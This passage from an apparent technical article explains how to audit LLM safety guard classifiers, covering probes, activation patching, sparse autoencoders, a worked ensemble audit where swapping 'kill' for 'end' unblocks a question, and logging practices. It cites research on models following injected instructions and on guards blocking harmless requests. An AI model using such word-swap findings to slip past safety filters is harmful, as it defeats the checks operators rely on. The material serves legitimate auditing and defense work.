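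LIME is also a surrogate, so an auditor needs to know how closely its sum of word weights reproduces the guard's scores on altered copies of the text that LIME wasn't fitted to. If the match is poor, the words it lists are not worth testing before others.

### Looking inside the network

With access to the guard's internal numbers, an auditor can try to trace the verdict through its layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score and works backwards, dividing the amount at each neuron among the neurons that fed it. If one input added 0.6 to a neuron and another added 0.2, a relevance of 0.8 splits into 0.6 and 0.2. With Φ for relevance, the total stays the same from layer to layer:

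$$\sum_j \Phi_j^{\ell} = \sum_k \Phi_k^{\ell+1}$$

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses this method on models that process images as well as text, and explains that transformers need special rules for the division. A constant total doesn't prove that the division is right, because a rule that gave the whole score to "please" would also preserve the total. For guards, the method is still mostly a proposal. *JavelinGuard* suggests it for deep multi-task designs but leaves it to future work.

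A probe can show whether a network's hidden vectors contain some piece of information, but not whether the network uses it. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) studied a language model that sometimes follows injected instructions. A simple probe could distinguish injections from harmless inputs with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including when the model went on to follow the injected instructions.

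To find where the information affects behaviour, the researchers used patching, which means replacing a hidden vector and letting the model continue. They used prompts that the model sometimes resists and sometimes obeys. When they replaced the layer 24 vector at the end of the prompt with the average from resisting runs, the chance of resistance rose from 57% to 93%.

Patching needs a control, just as deletion does. In layers 28 to 32, inserting the average vector from runs in which the model had *obeyed* also began to make it resist, so almost any disturbance there might have the same effect. The paper treats layer 24 as the clearest place to influence the decision but doesn't claim that the model makes the decision there.

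Word scores from probes also depend on the layer. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for different kinds of harm and used the one for employment scams to score words such as "confidential" and "client" across a model's layers. Several words scored high at first, lower in the middle layers and higher again later. An auditor who chose a layer after looking at the results could make a word appear important or unimportant.

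These experiments used general language models. The closest result on guards is Na's finding that a probe could detect a reasoning guard's verdict early in its written reasoning. This shows when the verdict can be detected, but not which words led to it.

A sparse autoencoder tries to turn hidden vectors into something people can read. It approximates each vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set:

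$$x \approx \sum_i z_i f_i, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

An auditor can look for features that are more active in wrongly blocked messages than in allowed ones. *SAFER* (2025) applied a similar procedure to a reward model, which scores answers during the training of language models. It picked out features whose activity differed strongly between preferred and rejected answers, asked GPT-4o to rate each one's relevance to safety, and kept those with the top rating. An audit should not filter features by that rating. If a classifier blocks messages because of their formatting, GPT-4o would probably rate the formatting feature as irrelevant, and the auditor would discard the feature that reveals the fault.

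*NExT-Guard* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the guard model Qwen3Guard, then used those features as warning signals while a response was still being written. This is evidence that the features carry information about harm, but it doesn't establish that they caused Qwen3Guard's own verdicts. Establishing that would require switching a feature off and running the guard again.

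The features are also difficult to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used them to make a language model more resistant to attacks, but found that interpreting individual features as explanations of behaviour "remains quite challenging".

Causal tracing changes internal components one by one and measures the effect on the output. Wang and colleagues used it to select the attention heads that ConsisGuard's training keeps coordinated. This applies internal evidence directly to a guard, but for training rather than auditing. A reviewer still could not tell from a list of attention heads which words led to a block.

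For most audits, deletions and matched prompts are a better place to start than internal methods, which can suggest what to test next, especially when a guard's verdicts change for no visible reason.

### An audit of one block by an ensemble

Suppose three guards score the question "How do I kill a process that ignores the stop signal?" at 0.90, 0.40 and 0.50. The system blocks any message with a mean score above 0.50, so it blocks this one, which has a mean of 0.60. The auditor first removes each guard in turn and averages the other two scores.

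| Guard | Score | Mean without this guard | Mean if this guard had scored 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.45 (allowed) | 0.32 (allowed) |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.70 (blocked) | 0.48 (allowed) |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.65 (blocked) | 0.45 (allowed) |

The first guard is the only one whose removal reverses the block, but a score of 0.05 from any one guard would also have let the question through (last column). Removing a guard shows the result from the other two alone, while lowering its score shows the result if it had rated the question harmless. Auditors who report that "the first guard caused the block" should specify which comparison they used. The first guard has the largest effect in both, so the words that affected its score are the ones to test next.

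The other two scores add up to 0.90, so the first guard's score would have to fall to 0.60 or below for the system to allow the question. The auditor replaces one word at a time and runs all three guards again, since an edit can change any of the scores.

| Change | First | Second | Third | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Blocked |
| "kill" to "end" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.38 | Allowed |
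| "ignores" to "misses" | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.57 | Blocked |
| "process" to "program" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Blocked |

The auditor compares the effect of replacing "kill" with the effects of replacing "ignores" and "process". The auditor can now report that the system would have allowed the question with "end" instead of "kill", and that the change came almost entirely from the first guard. Testing matched pairs on other subjects would then show whether the fault is general or limited to this sentence. If it is general, engineers can retrain the first guard or give it less weight, then rerun the attack tests to check that the system still catches real threats.

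None of this is possible months later unless the operator kept the right records. For each decision, or at least for each block and a sample of allowed messages, the log should contain:

- the exact text that the guards received, including earlier turns of the conversation and any cuts to fit a length limit
- the version of each guard, including its encoder and the software that splits text into tokens
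- the score from every guard in an ensemble and every head in a multi-task model
- the thresholds, the rule for combining scores and any weights in force at the time
- the policy text and the list of category names, if the guard reads them
- any written reasoning, with the random seed and settings that produced it

The operator also has to keep old versions of the guard and be able to run them. A logged score of 0.90 is of limited use if nobody can run the version that produced it. An operator using a closed service may not be able to keep old versions, and should run a fixed set of test messages after every update and save the results. The logs will contain some of the most sensitive things users write, so the operator should restrict who can read them and delete them after a set period.

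### The limits of testing from outside

Tests can establish a guard's error rate on a defined kind of message even if the guard doesn't explain its decisions. If a guard makes no mistakes on n such messages drawn at random, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. LLaDA-Guard blocked none of the 339 NotInject prompts. If those prompts were a random sample of harmless messages with trigger words, its false positive rate on such messages would be below about 0.9%. A service that receives 100,000 of these messages a day could still block almost 900 of them needlessly.

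The prompts are not a random sample, because a language model wrote them around 113 chosen words. Attackers don't choose messages at random either, so a low rate of missed attacks in a test is weak evidence of how a guard would perform against an attacker who can keep trying until something works. A single failure is still conclusive. A guard that blocks "How to kill a computer process?" but allows the same question with "stop" in place of "kill" has treated two equivalent requests differently, whatever the reason.

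An error rate also can't show why a guard blocked a particular message. A guard may block questions 19 percentage points more often when they contain "kill" and still have blocked this one because of another word. Editing the message gives better evidence, but only about the edits the auditor tries. When either of two words is enough for a block, the auditor has to delete both together to find the cause. A message of 30 words has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and no known fast method is guaranteed to find the smallest group whose deletion would make a neural guard allow the message.
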